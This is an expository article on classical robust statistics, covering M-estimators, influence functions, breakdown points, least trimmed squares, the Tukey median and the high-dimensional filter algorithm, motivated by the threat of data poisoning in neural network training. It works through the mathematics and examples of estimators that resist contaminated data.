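# Classical robust statistics and why its guarantees fail for deep neural networks

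## What does classical robust statistics guarantee, and what does it assume?

Robust statistics studies how to get good estimates from data that are partly wrong. The errors may come from a slipped decimal point, a faulty instrument, records of the wrong population, or someone who wants the estimate to be wrong. Since the 1960s, statisticians have built estimators that stay close to the truth despite such errors. They have also proved how far a given share of bad data can push these estimates, and how large a share it takes to make them worthless.

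Neural networks learn from data too, often from millions of images or web pages that no person has checked. An attacker can exploit this by *data poisoning*, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. Whether the classical proofs cover this case depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to see in problems small enough to work by hand.

Suppose somebody measures a length five times and gets 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The mean and the median are both 10.0. If the last value is replaced by 1000, the mean jumps to 1039.8/5 = 207.96. The median, which is the middle value in order of size, stays at 10.0, and would stay there even if the bad value were a billion. So one bad value out of five can move the mean anywhere, but it takes three to do the same to the median.

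### Where the theory came from

For a century and a half after Gauss, statisticians handled values like the 1000 roughly by deleting them and averaging the rest. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, grants that any halfway reasonable rule for rejecting outliers will prevent the worst damage. But many errors do not stand out, and large ones can hide smaller ones by inflating the apparent spread of the data. Hampel collected figures from engineering, industry, seismology and a medical clinic, and concluded that 5–10% of the values in a data set are usually wrong.

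Hampel's example from real data is a list of ten differences in hours of sleep under two drugs, published in 1905 and then copied into many textbooks as normally distributed data. One value, 4.6, lies far from the others. The mean difference is 1.58, while all the robust estimates Hampel tried fall between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval from a trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom 20% of values and averages the rest, is about half as long as the one from the ordinary mean.

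A 1960 paper by John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, turned this from a matter of good habits into a theory. Tukey mixed standard normal data with a small share of normal data three times as spread out, a contamination far too mild to notice by eye. With a 10% share, the mean falls to about 70% efficiency, meaning that the best estimator would get the same precision from 70% of the data. Measures of spread are even more sensitive. On perfectly normal data, the standard deviation is more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, as R. A. Fisher had insisted in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington. In Tukey's mixture, the mean absolute deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once just 0.18% of the data come from the wider distribution. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with apparently being the first to see that standard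 procedures could be this sensitive to such small departures from normality.

Peter Huber's 1964 paper supplied the mathematics. It defined what it means for a statistical model to be approximately right, and for that reason Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the field. Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis added two measures of robustness, the influence function and the breakdown point, which he later published in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) and *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974). In 1983 David Donoho and Huber defined a finite-sample version of the breakdown point that doesn't involve probability. A year later Peter Rousseeuw used it to show that even regression can tolerate bad values in nearly half the data.

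### Two models of bad data

Let $P$ be the distribution we want to learn about, and let $\varepsilon$ be the *contamination fraction*, the share of the data that is wrong or chosen by an attacker. An *outlier* is any data point that does not come from $P$, even if it looks ordinary, as a made-up value of 10.05 would in the list of lengths.

Huber's contamination model is a mixture,

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q .$$

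*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes the standard contamination model as drawing each observation from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise from an unknown distribution $Q$. It adds that the theory often requires $Q$ to be symmetric. Symmetric contamination makes an estimate noisier without pulling it to one side, so this assumption suits careless errors better than deliberate ones.

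In the stronger version, an adversary looks at the sample of $n$ clean points, picks any $\varepsilon n$ of them, and replaces them with whatever values do the most damage. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, names two advantages this adversary has over the one in Huber's model: it sees the sample before acting, and it can remove good points as well as add bad ones. Someone who uploads a few doctored pictures to a website, hoping a scraper will collect them, is closer to Huber's model, while someone with write access to the collected data set is the strong adversary.

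In both models, each data point is either good or bad as a whole. This is restrictive when points have many coordinates. If each coordinate of a 100-dimensional point is independently wrong with probability 1%, only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the points are entirely clean. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) shows that standard high-breakdown estimators perform badly under this componentwise contamination in high dimensions.

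### M-estimators and their losses

The mean of a sample is the number $T$ that minimises $\sum_i (x_i-T)^2$. Huber generalised this by replacing the square with a chosen loss $\rho$. An estimate that minimises $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$ is called an *M-estimator*. When $\rho$ has a derivative $\psi = \rho'$, the minimising $T$ satisfies $\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0$, so $\psi(x_i-T)$ measures how strongly each point pulls on the estimate. Most of what follows uses four losses.

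| Loss | $\rho(t)$ | Pull $\psi(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | $t^2/2$ | $t$ |
| Absolute | $\lvert t\rvert$ | $\operatorname{sign}(t)$ |
| Huber | $t^2/2$ if $\lvert t\rvert \le k$, otherwise $k\lvert t\rvert - k^2/2$ | $t$, clipped to the range $-k$ to $k$ |
| Tukey's biweight | $\frac{c^2}{6}\left[1-(1-t^2/c^2)^3\right]$ if $\lvert t\rvert \le c$, otherwise $c^2/6$ | $t(1-t^2/c^2)^2$ if $\lvert t\rvert \le c$, otherwise $0$ |

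Squared loss gives the mean, and a point pulls in proportion to its distance. Absolute loss gives the median, where every point pulls equally hard. Huber's loss is a compromise: it treats nearby points as the mean does and caps the pull of distant ones. The biweight goes further and lets the pull fall back to zero, so that a point beyond distance $c$ has no effect. On the corrupted lengths, the Huber estimate with $k=0.15$ is 10.0, and the biweight estimate with $c=0.5$ is 9.95, exactly the mean of the four good values. (In practice one sets $k$ and $c$ as multiples of the noise level, and must estimate that robustly too.)

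The Huber loss is more than a sensible compromise. Suppose $P$ is standard normal and $Q$ is symmetric but otherwise as bad as possible. Huber proved that his estimator then has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, provided that $k$ solves

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the normal density and cumulative distribution function. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this gives $k \approx 1.14$ and a worst-case variance of about 1.49, in units where the mean of clean data has variance 1. The mean of contaminated data has no worst case at all, because $Q$ can be as spread out as one likes. This is the flavour of guarantee that the classical theory offers: a stated class of bad data, a number that holds over the whole class, and a proof that no other estimator gets a smaller one.

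### The influence function

Huber's theory leans on the convenient shape of the normal distribution. Hampel wanted something that would work for any estimator, and took the route an engineer would take, which is to differentiate. Treat the estimate $T(F)$ as a function of the distribution $F$ of the data. The *influence function* is the rate at which the estimate changes when one puts an infinitesimal weight on a single data point $x$:

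$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t},$$

with $\delta_x$ the distribution that puts all its mass at $x$.

For the mean, the new value is $(1-t)\mu + tx$, so the influence function is $x-\mu$. It grows without limit as $x$ moves away. For the median $m$ of a distribution with density $f$ it is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-m)}{2f(m)},$$

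which on standard normal data is $\pm 1.25$ however far away $x$ lies. For a general M-estimator, put the perturbed distribution into the equation that defines $T$, which gives $(1-t)\,\mathrm{E}_F[\psi(X-T_t)] + t\,\psi(x-T_t)=0$, and differentiate at $t=0$. The result is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\psi(x-T)}{\mathrm{E}_F[\psi'(X-T)]} .$$

So the influence function is the pull $\psi$, rescaled, and an M-estimator has bounded influence when its $\psi$ is bounded. The denominator is the average curvature of the loss at the minimum, which must be positive for the formula to make sense. If the loss is flat around its minimum, it does not determine the estimate precisely, and a tiny weight on one point might move the estimate a long way.

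The influence function also determines how much precision a robust estimator loses on clean data. An estimator's large-sample variance is the average of $\mathrm{IF}(x)^2$ over the data distribution. On standard normal data, this is 1 for the mean and $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ for the median, so using the median on clean data wastes over a third of the observations. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) reports that among estimators of the centre of normal data whose influence stays below a chosen bound, the one with the smallest variance is again Huber's.

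### Worst bias and the breakdown point

A derivative describes small changes. Ten per cent of bad data is not small, and for the median one can work out its exact effect. Let $P$ be standard normal, with infinitely many data points, and let $Q$ put all its mass far to the right. The median of the mixture is then the point $b$ at which $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b) = \tfrac12$, so the worst bias is

$$b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

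At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 0.14 standard deviations. The influence function predicts $0.1 \times 1.25 = 0.125$, which is not far off.

| Contamination fraction | Bias predicted by the influence function | Exact worst bias of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.06 |

No translation-equivariant estimator (one that moves by $a$ when every data point moves by $a$) has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. This is because, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same distribution can result from 10% contamination of a normal centred at $-0.14$ or of a normal centred at $+0.14$. The data can't distinguish the two cases, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.14 in one of them. More data would not help. Kamath states that the median's error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$,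 and only the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows.

The strong adversary can shift the median nearly twice as far as Huber's can, by moving the lowest tenth of the sample far to the right. The median then lands at the point $b$ where $\Phi(b) - 0.1 = \tfrac12$, which is about 0.25. The error is still bounded, and 0.25 standard deviations is often tolerable.

The bias becomes infinite as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. In the finite-sample form of Donoho and Huber, take a sample $X$ of $n$ points, let $X'$ range over all samples obtained by replacing $m$ of them with arbitrary values, and set

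$$\varepsilon^* = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'} \lVert T(X') - T(X)\rVert = \infty\right\}.$$

The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which people round to zero. The median's is one half in large samples. A trimmed mean that drops a share $\alpha$ at each end breaks down at $\alpha$. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that every M-estimator of location with a symmetric loss and a bounded, nondecreasing $\psi$, including the one with Huber's own loss, has a breakdown point of one half. One half is also the maximum, because an attacker with more bad points than good ones can build a false data set that looks exactly like a shifted copy of the true one and outnumbers it.

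Hampel meant the breakdown point and the influence function to be used together. In his discussion of *Breakdown and Groups* (2005), he recalls needing some indication of how far from the model the influence function's linear approximation stays useful. The simplest one he could think of was the distance to the nearest place where the estimate becomes infinite. His rule of thumb is that linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half. The table suggests this is somewhat optimistic for the median, since at half its breakdown point (the row for 0.25) the linear prediction is already more than a quarter too low.

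An estimator with a high breakdown point can still have a large error. The median does not break down at 49% contamination, but it can be two standard deviations from the true value. Huber considered uncritical insistence on breakdown points near 50% as foolish as uncritical use of methods with breakdown points below 5%. Breakdown also needs a different definition for quantities with a limited range, such as a correlation, because their estimates cannot become arbitrarily large. Hampel's original definition covered this case by defining breakdown as bad data driving the estimate to the edge of its range, but he notes that this version never became popular.

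### Leverage points

In regression, each data point is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ rather than a single number. The model is $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \text{noise}$ with $p$ unknown coefficients $\theta$, and the M-estimator minimises $\sum_i \rho(y_i - x_i^\top\theta)$. Bad values of $y$ have much the same effect as bad values in the single-number case, but bad values of $x$ behave differently.

Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five good points at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5$ with $y = x$, and one bad point at $x = 100$, $y = 0$. The true slope is 1. Least squares gives $55/10055 = 0.0055$. Absolute loss, which worked well for the lengths, gives exactly 0. For any slope $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the good points contribute $15(1-\theta)$ to the total loss and the bad point contributes $100\,\theta$, so the total is smallest at $\theta = 0$. Huber's loss with $k=1$ gives about 0.0015.

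A point with an extreme $x$ is a *leverage point*, and the name fits: a tiny change of slope moves the line a long way at $x=100$. The influence function for regression makes the mechanism explicit. It is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x_0,y_0) = M^{-1}\,\psi(r_0)\,x_0, \qquad M = \mathrm{E}\big[\psi'(r)\,xx^\top\big],$$

where $r_0$ is the residual, the vertical distance from the point to the fitted line. A bounded $\psi$ caps the factor that depends on the residual. It does nothing about the factor $x_0$.

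Changing to another convex loss does not help. Suppose an attacker picks any false slope $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ and puts one bad point at $x = L$, $y = \theta_{\text{bad}}L$. A line with slope $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ fits the bad point perfectly, and its loss on the good points does not depend on $L$. Any other slope $\theta$ has a total loss of at least $\rho(L(\theta_{\text{bad}}-\theta))$ because of the bad point. If $\rho$ grows without limit, this exceeds the loss for $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ once $L$ is large enough. The attacker can therefore move the minimum as close to $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ as they wish, so the breakdown point is $1/n$. Every convex loss with its minimum at zero grows without limit (unless it is constant), so every convex M-estimator of regression fails in this way. The biweight avoids this failure because it levels off at $c^2/6$, but a loss that levels off is not convex.

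Statisticians first tried reducing the weight of points with extreme $x$, which bounds the influence function. But according to *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984), the estimators of this kind then in use had a breakdown point of at most $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. That is a third for a straight line with a slope and an intercept, and 1% for a model with 99 coefficients.

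### Least trimmed squares

Rousseeuw's own remedy was to leave the square alone and change the sum. Order the squared residuals from smallest to largest, $r^2_{(1)} \le \dots \le r^2_{(n)}$, and minimise only the first $h$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\theta), \qquad h \approx n/2 .$$

This is *least trimmed squares*, the original example of a *trimmed loss*, which drops the points with the largest errors and sums the loss over the rest. In the six-point example, take $h = 4$. A slope of 1 fits four good points exactly, so its loss is 0. A slope of 0 fits the bad point, but the sum must also include three good points, so its loss is $1+4+9 = 14$.

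The general argument is a matter of counting. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ points are bad and at least $h$ good ones remain. The true coefficients give some moderate score on those $h$ good points. A rival fit must also account for $h$ points, of which at least $h-m$ are good. If the rival is wildly wrong, it can pass close to at most $p-1$ good points, provided that the good points are in general position (any $p$ of them determine the coefficients). So whenever $h - m \ge p$, the rival has at least one enormous residual that it cannot trim away, and loses. With $h = \lfloor n/2\rfloor + 1$ this gives the breakdown point in Rousseeuw's theorem,

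$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\lfloor n/2\rfloor - p + 2}{n},$$

which tends to 50% as $n$ grows with $p$ fixed.

Rousseeuw used simulated data to test a closely related estimator, which minimises the median of the squared residuals and has the same breakdown point. Thirty good points followed a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, and twenty bad ones sat in a cluster around $(7, 2)$. Least squares gave a slope of $-0.47$. Huber's M-estimator and two estimators that downweight extreme $x$ gave almost the same line as least squares. The least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. The bad cluster pulled the least-squares line so close to itself that the largest residuals belonged to good points, so deleting the worst-fitting points after the fit would have removed good data.

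Least trimmed squares is inefficient on clean data and hard to compute. On clean normal data, with $h$ at half the sample, its efficiency is only about 7%, although refitting by least squares without the exposed outliers recovers most of the lost efficiency. Computation is the more serious problem because the loss function has many local minima and, as Zuo (2022) points out in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, there is no formula like the one for least squares. Checking every subset is impractical, since 50 points have about 120 trillion subsets of size 26. The usual shortcut is to draw $p$ points at random, fit them exactly, score the fit, and repeat until at least one draw has probably contained no outlier. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* gives the number of draws needed for a 99% chance of this when 20% of the data are outliers as 398 for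 20 variables, over 322,000 for 50, and more than 22 billion for 100. Faster heuristics exist, but *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator* notes that they do not guarantee the accuracy of the result. The theorem applies to the true minimum, which the program may not have found.

### The vocabulary of neural networks

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. The numbers $\theta$ that determine the function are its *parameters*. For much of the 2010s, the standard kind for images was the *convolutional network*. Each of its convolutional layers slides small filters across its input, computes a weighted sum at each position, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and one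 constant, so a first layer with 64 such filters has 1,792 parameters, and deeper layers have many more.

Training means choosing $\theta$ so as to make a sum over the training examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The *loss* $\ell$ for classification is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Minimizing the total loss over the training data has the form of an M-estimator. Like the squared loss, the cross-entropy is unbounded, so an example contributes a large term when the network gives its recorded label a probability near zero, whether the network or the label is wrong.

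No known formula gives the minimum of $L$, so we search for it with *gradient descent*. This method starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step opposite the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$, which is the direction of steepest increase. Each step updates the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all $n$, which is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

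Where gradient descent ends up depends on the shape of $L$. A *convex loss* has no separate valleys, so every *stationary point*, a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero, is a global minimum, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches one from any starting point. With a *non-convex loss*, any stationary point it reaches may be a global minimum, a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

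For the five lengths 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 1000, the total loss is convex in $T$ if the loss is squared, absolute or Huber. With the biweight at $c=0.5$, the total loss has two local minima, 0.065 at $T=9.95$ and 0.167 at $T=1000$. Every pull is zero on the plateau between them, so a search that starts from the mean, 207.96, never moves. Statisticians deal with this by starting from the median, which works because a good starting point is easy to find when estimating a single number.

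A model is *overparameterised* when it has more parameters than are needed to fit every training example. ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, has about 11 million parameters. People commonly train it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, so the network has more than 200 parameters for each image.

### What the guarantees assume

Some of the conditions behind these results are explicit in the theorems, but others are easy to overlook because they are so natural for five measurements of a length.

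1. Most of the data points come from one distribution, the one to be learned. The bad points are a minority, and the good ones resemble each other closely enough to outvote them.

2. The parameter is identifiable: different values of it imply different distributions of the data, so that there is one true value for the estimate to be near. In regression, the requirement that any $p$ good points determine the coefficients does this work.

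3. Data far outnumber parameters. Huber's 1973 theory of M-estimators in regression lets $p$ grow, but only so slowly that $p^3/n$ tends to zero. With 1,000 points, Rousseeuw's formula gives a breakdown point of 49% for 10 coefficients and 10% for 400. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) puts the limit for Huber's estimator at a contamination fraction of about 0.19 when there are two observations per parameter, even though the contamination there affects only the errors in $y$.

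4. The computer finds the minimum that the definition names. For a convex loss this is routine. For least trimmed squares it is a hope that weakens as the number of variables grows.

5. Harm means a large error in the estimate. The influence function, the worst bias and the breakdown point all measure how far $T$ has moved, and an estimate that has hardly moved counts as safe.

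## How were the guarantees carried to data with thousands of dimensions?

A colour photograph of 58 × 58 pixels is a list of about 10,000 numbers. Suppose we want the average of many such lists, and some of them are bad. Taking the median of each number separately can do worse than the plain mean in high dimensions, even though the median worked well for the five lengths.

### The √d problem

Suppose the clean points come from a normal distribution in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, with its centre at 0 and variance 1 in every direction. An attacker controls a share $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the data and puts every bad point at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. No coordinate of these points looks odd, since 1 is one standard deviation from the centre. Their distance from the centre, $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, is also ordinary. The squared distance of a clean point is a sum of 10,000 squared standard normal values,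 with mean 10,000 and standard deviation 141, so nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre. A rule that deletes distant points therefore can't remove the bad ones without removing clean ones.

The mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, so by Pythagoras it moves a total distance of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. The median of each coordinate moves by 0.14, the worst bias for a single number, because a bad value of 1 shifts a median as much as a bad value of a billion does. The total distance across all coordinates is then 14 for the median.

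These errors are serious, even though the data points lie 100 from the centre. Along the line from the true centre to the estimate, the clean points have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate that is off by 10 is ten standard deviations from the truth.

Another candidate is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls on it with the same force. The bad points all pull one way, while the clean points surround it and their pulls mostly cancel. Once the estimate has moved a distance $t$ towards the bad points, the clean points pull it back with an average force of about $t/\sqrt{d+t^2}$. The forces balance where $0.9\,t/\sqrt{d+t^2} = 0.1$, at $t \approx 11$. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) proved that an attacker can always force an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ on the geometric median.

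All three errors are about $\sqrt d = 100$ times as large as the error the same contamination causes when estimating a single number. To keep the error below one standard deviation, we would need a contamination fraction of about 1% or less, and this limit shrinks as $d$ grows.

### The Tukey median

In the 1970s Tukey proposed a median that avoids this problem. Take a candidate point $\theta$, cut the space in two with a flat boundary through $\theta$, and count the share of the data on one side. The *depth* of $\theta$ is the smallest share that any such cut can produce:

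$$\tau(\theta) = \min_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \frac1n\,\#\{i : v^\top X_i \le v^\top\theta\}.$$

The *Tukey median* is the deepest point. For a single number it is the ordinary median.

In the example, the true centre has a depth of at least 0.45, because every cut through it leaves half of the clean 90% on each side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, so its depth is also at least 0.45. If it lies at distance $t$ from the centre, the data on its far side consist of a share $0.9\,\Phi(-t)$ of clean points and at most 0.1 of bad ones. The total can reach 0.45 only if $\Phi(-t)$ is at least 0.39, which means $t \le 0.28$. So with unlimited data the Tukey median lies within 0.28 of the truth in any dimension, wherever the attacker puts the bad points. For $n$ data points, Kamath gives an error of at most order $\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon$, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant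 factor.

The Tukey median is hard to find because it has to be central in every direction at once, and there are far too many directions to try. Computing it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Similar results hold for most other classical robust estimators in high dimensions. Huber complained in 1997 that the then-recent methods with high breakdown points could not handle even a regression on 2,000 observations of 50 variables. According to Kamath, until 2016 every known method either took time exponential in the dimension $d$ or had an error that grew as a power of $d$.

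However, NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data sets. If 90% of the points come from a normal distribution, the data are far from the worst case, and two groups independently found how to exploit this.

### The filter

Bad points can each look ordinary, but they can shift the mean far only if they lie in a similar direction from the clean centre. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is bad and its average lies at distance $D$ from the clean centre, it shifts the mean by $\varepsilon D$ and adds at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the bad average and the clean centre. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $D = 100$, so the shift is 10 and the added variance is 900.

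*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) turned this into an algorithm called the *filter*. It first deletes any points impossibly far from the rest, then runs as follows.

1. Compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which their variance $\lambda$ is largest. This is the leading eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$, which standard software finds quickly.
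3. If $\lambda \le 1 + C\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is a constant, return $\hat\mu$ and stop.
4. Otherwise, project all points onto $v$ and find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would put there.
5. Delete the points beyond the cutoff and go back to step 1.

In the example, the filter's first pass finds a variance of $0.9 + 0.09 \times 100^2 \approx 901$ along the direction of $(1,\dots,1)$ and 0.9 in every other direction. Projected onto that direction and measured from $\hat\mu$, the clean points cluster around $-10$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad points are at $+90$. The cutoff must allow for error in $\hat\mu$, so the published rule adds a slack of $3\sqrt{\varepsilon(\lambda-1)}$, here about 28. Any cutoff between roughly 32 and 90 then removes every bad point and no clean one. On the second pass, the variance is close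 to 1 in every direction, and the filter returns the mean of the clean points.

A cleverer attacker would spread the bad points out. Suppose they form equal groups in several perpendicular directions, all still at distance 100:

| Number of groups | Shift of the mean | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 901 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

With 10,000 groups, the filter cannot detect the attack, but the attack does almost no harm. This trade-off is central to the guarantee. If the variance in every direction is at most 1.23 (the threshold in step 3 with $C=1$), Huber's attacker can have moved the mean by at most 0.19.

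The filter sometimes deletes clean points. But at most about a quarter of the points beyond the cutoff can be clean, so each pass removes more bad points than clean ones. The number of passes is at most $d$ times logarithmic factors, which keeps the running time polynomial.

The bad points can also shift the mean in a direction other than the one with the largest variance. Lai and colleagues describe an attacker who places a tenth of the bad points symmetrically along one axis, which inflates the variance there without moving the mean, and uses the rest to shift the mean in a perpendicular direction. The filter handles this by deleting the symmetric points first. Lai and colleagues instead split the space into the half of the directions with the largest variances and the half with the smallest. In the low-variance half, the ordinary mean is accurate. They repeat the procedure in the other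 half until a single dimension is left, where they take the median. For 10,000 dimensions this takes 13 or 14 halvings. The error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$, so it grows very slowly with the dimension $d$.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) report in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that a direct implementation of the original filter removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios because its thresholds were too cautious. They tuned the thresholds to the data and tested the new version on simulated data with up to hundreds of dimensions. The error of all earlier methods grew as a power of the dimension, while the tuned filter's error was almost indistinguishable from sampling noise. They also tried the filter on genetic data from Europeans, whose two leading principal components (the directions of largest variance) reproduce a rough map of Europe.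 A small number of corrupted samples made the map unrecognizable, and the filter restored it.

### Stability

The proof assumes nothing about the bad points. What it needs is a property of the clean ones called *stability*: deleting a small share of them, however maliciously, must barely change their mean or their variance in any direction. Formally, a set of $n$ points is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable around $\mu$ if every subset $S$ of at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ points satisfies

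$$\lVert \mu_S - \mu\rVert \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert \Sigma_S - I\rVert \le \delta^2/\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the mean and covariance of the subset, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the second norm is the largest deviation of the variance from 1 in any direction.

For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, we can calculate the worst effect of deleting points. Removing the highest 10% along some direction moves the mean of the rest by about 0.195. Deleting any 10% leaves the variance in every direction between 0.62 and 1.11. For small $\varepsilon$, the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of a normal distribution lies around $\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations out, so deleting it moves the mean by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is where the logarithm in the error bound comes from.

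Stability limits how far an attacker can shift the mean by deleting good points, and the variance check in step 3 limits how far they can shift it by adding bad ones. In Kamath's formulation, if a contaminated version of a stable data set does not have large variance in any direction, its mean is within order $\delta$ of the true mean.

Jacob Steinhardt, Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant use the name *resilience* for a closely related condition that concerns only the mean. It gives a short argument that robust estimation is possible. If 10 of 100 points are bad, one can search for any 90 points whose mean barely moves when any 10 of them are deleted. At least 80 of the 90 must be good. Those 80 make up most of the chosen set and most of the good set, so if both sets are resilient, both of their means are close to the mean of the 80 and therefore to each other, whatever the bad points are.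 This search goes through an astronomical number of subsets, which the filter avoids by using variances.

Stability can fail on clean data. Suppose 5% of the clean points belong to a subgroup whose centre is 20 away from the centre of the other points. Deleting the subgroup moves the mean by 1, and its presence raises the variance along one direction to about 20. The filter would remove these points just as it would remove an attacker's, and without further information no algorithm could tell the two cases apart. Researchers have since run such filters on the gradients of general models and on the internal features of neural networks, where no known distribution guarantees that the clean points are stable.

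### Error bounds and sample sizes

For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter's error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second is the error that contamination adds. The table gives this added error for three kinds of problem, along with the sample size that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved sufficient in 2017. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors in the first and third rows, so the last column shows only the scale.

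| Problem | Error due to contamination | Samples needed | For $d=10{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of normal data, known covariance | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
| Mean of any data with variance at most 1 in every direction | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $(d/\varepsilon)\log d$ | 0.9 million |
| Covariance of normal data | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, relative to the true covariance | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 billion |

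The second row covers far more distributions, but its error is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of roughly $\varepsilon$. A better algorithm wouldn't reduce this error much. For example, a quantity might usually be 0 but equal $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so that its variance is below 1 and its mean is $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The same data could come from a quantity that is always 0, with a share $\varepsilon$ of bad points added at $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$, or 0.16 at 10% contamination, in one of the two cases.

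The jump in the third row matters because the filter's stopping rule requires knowing the variance of the clean data. If clean data had a variance of 900 in some direction, as real measurements well might, step 3 would wrongly flag it as an attack. To learn the covariance robustly, one has to look for suspicious fourth moments instead of suspicious variances, and estimate about $d^2/2$ separate matrix entries.

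Even the first row requires many data points by the standards of neural networks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a vector with one entry for each of ResNet-18's 11 million parameters would require about 1.1 billion points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

### What fast algorithms may be unable to do

The filter's error exceeds that of the Tukey median by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Kamath cites a 2017 lower bound by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart as evidence that no fast algorithm can remove this factor. The bound applies to *statistical query* algorithms, which choose functions of the data and receive the average of each, with an error about as large as sampling noise, but never see individual data points. It is proved unconditionally for this class, but extending it to all fast algorithms requires assuming that algorithms outside the class do no better.

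That assumption has failed before. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, give the example of recovering a hidden signal from noisy four-way arrays with $p$ entries along each side. Fast statistical query algorithms need at least about $p^3$ samples, but methods based on eigenvectors succeed with about $p^2$. Researchers also commonly assume that if no low-degree polynomial of the data can detect the signal, no fast algorithm can. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a counterexample from robust statistics. It seems reasonable to treat both kinds of lower bound as good guides to which known techniques will fail, and as weaker evidence about untried ones.

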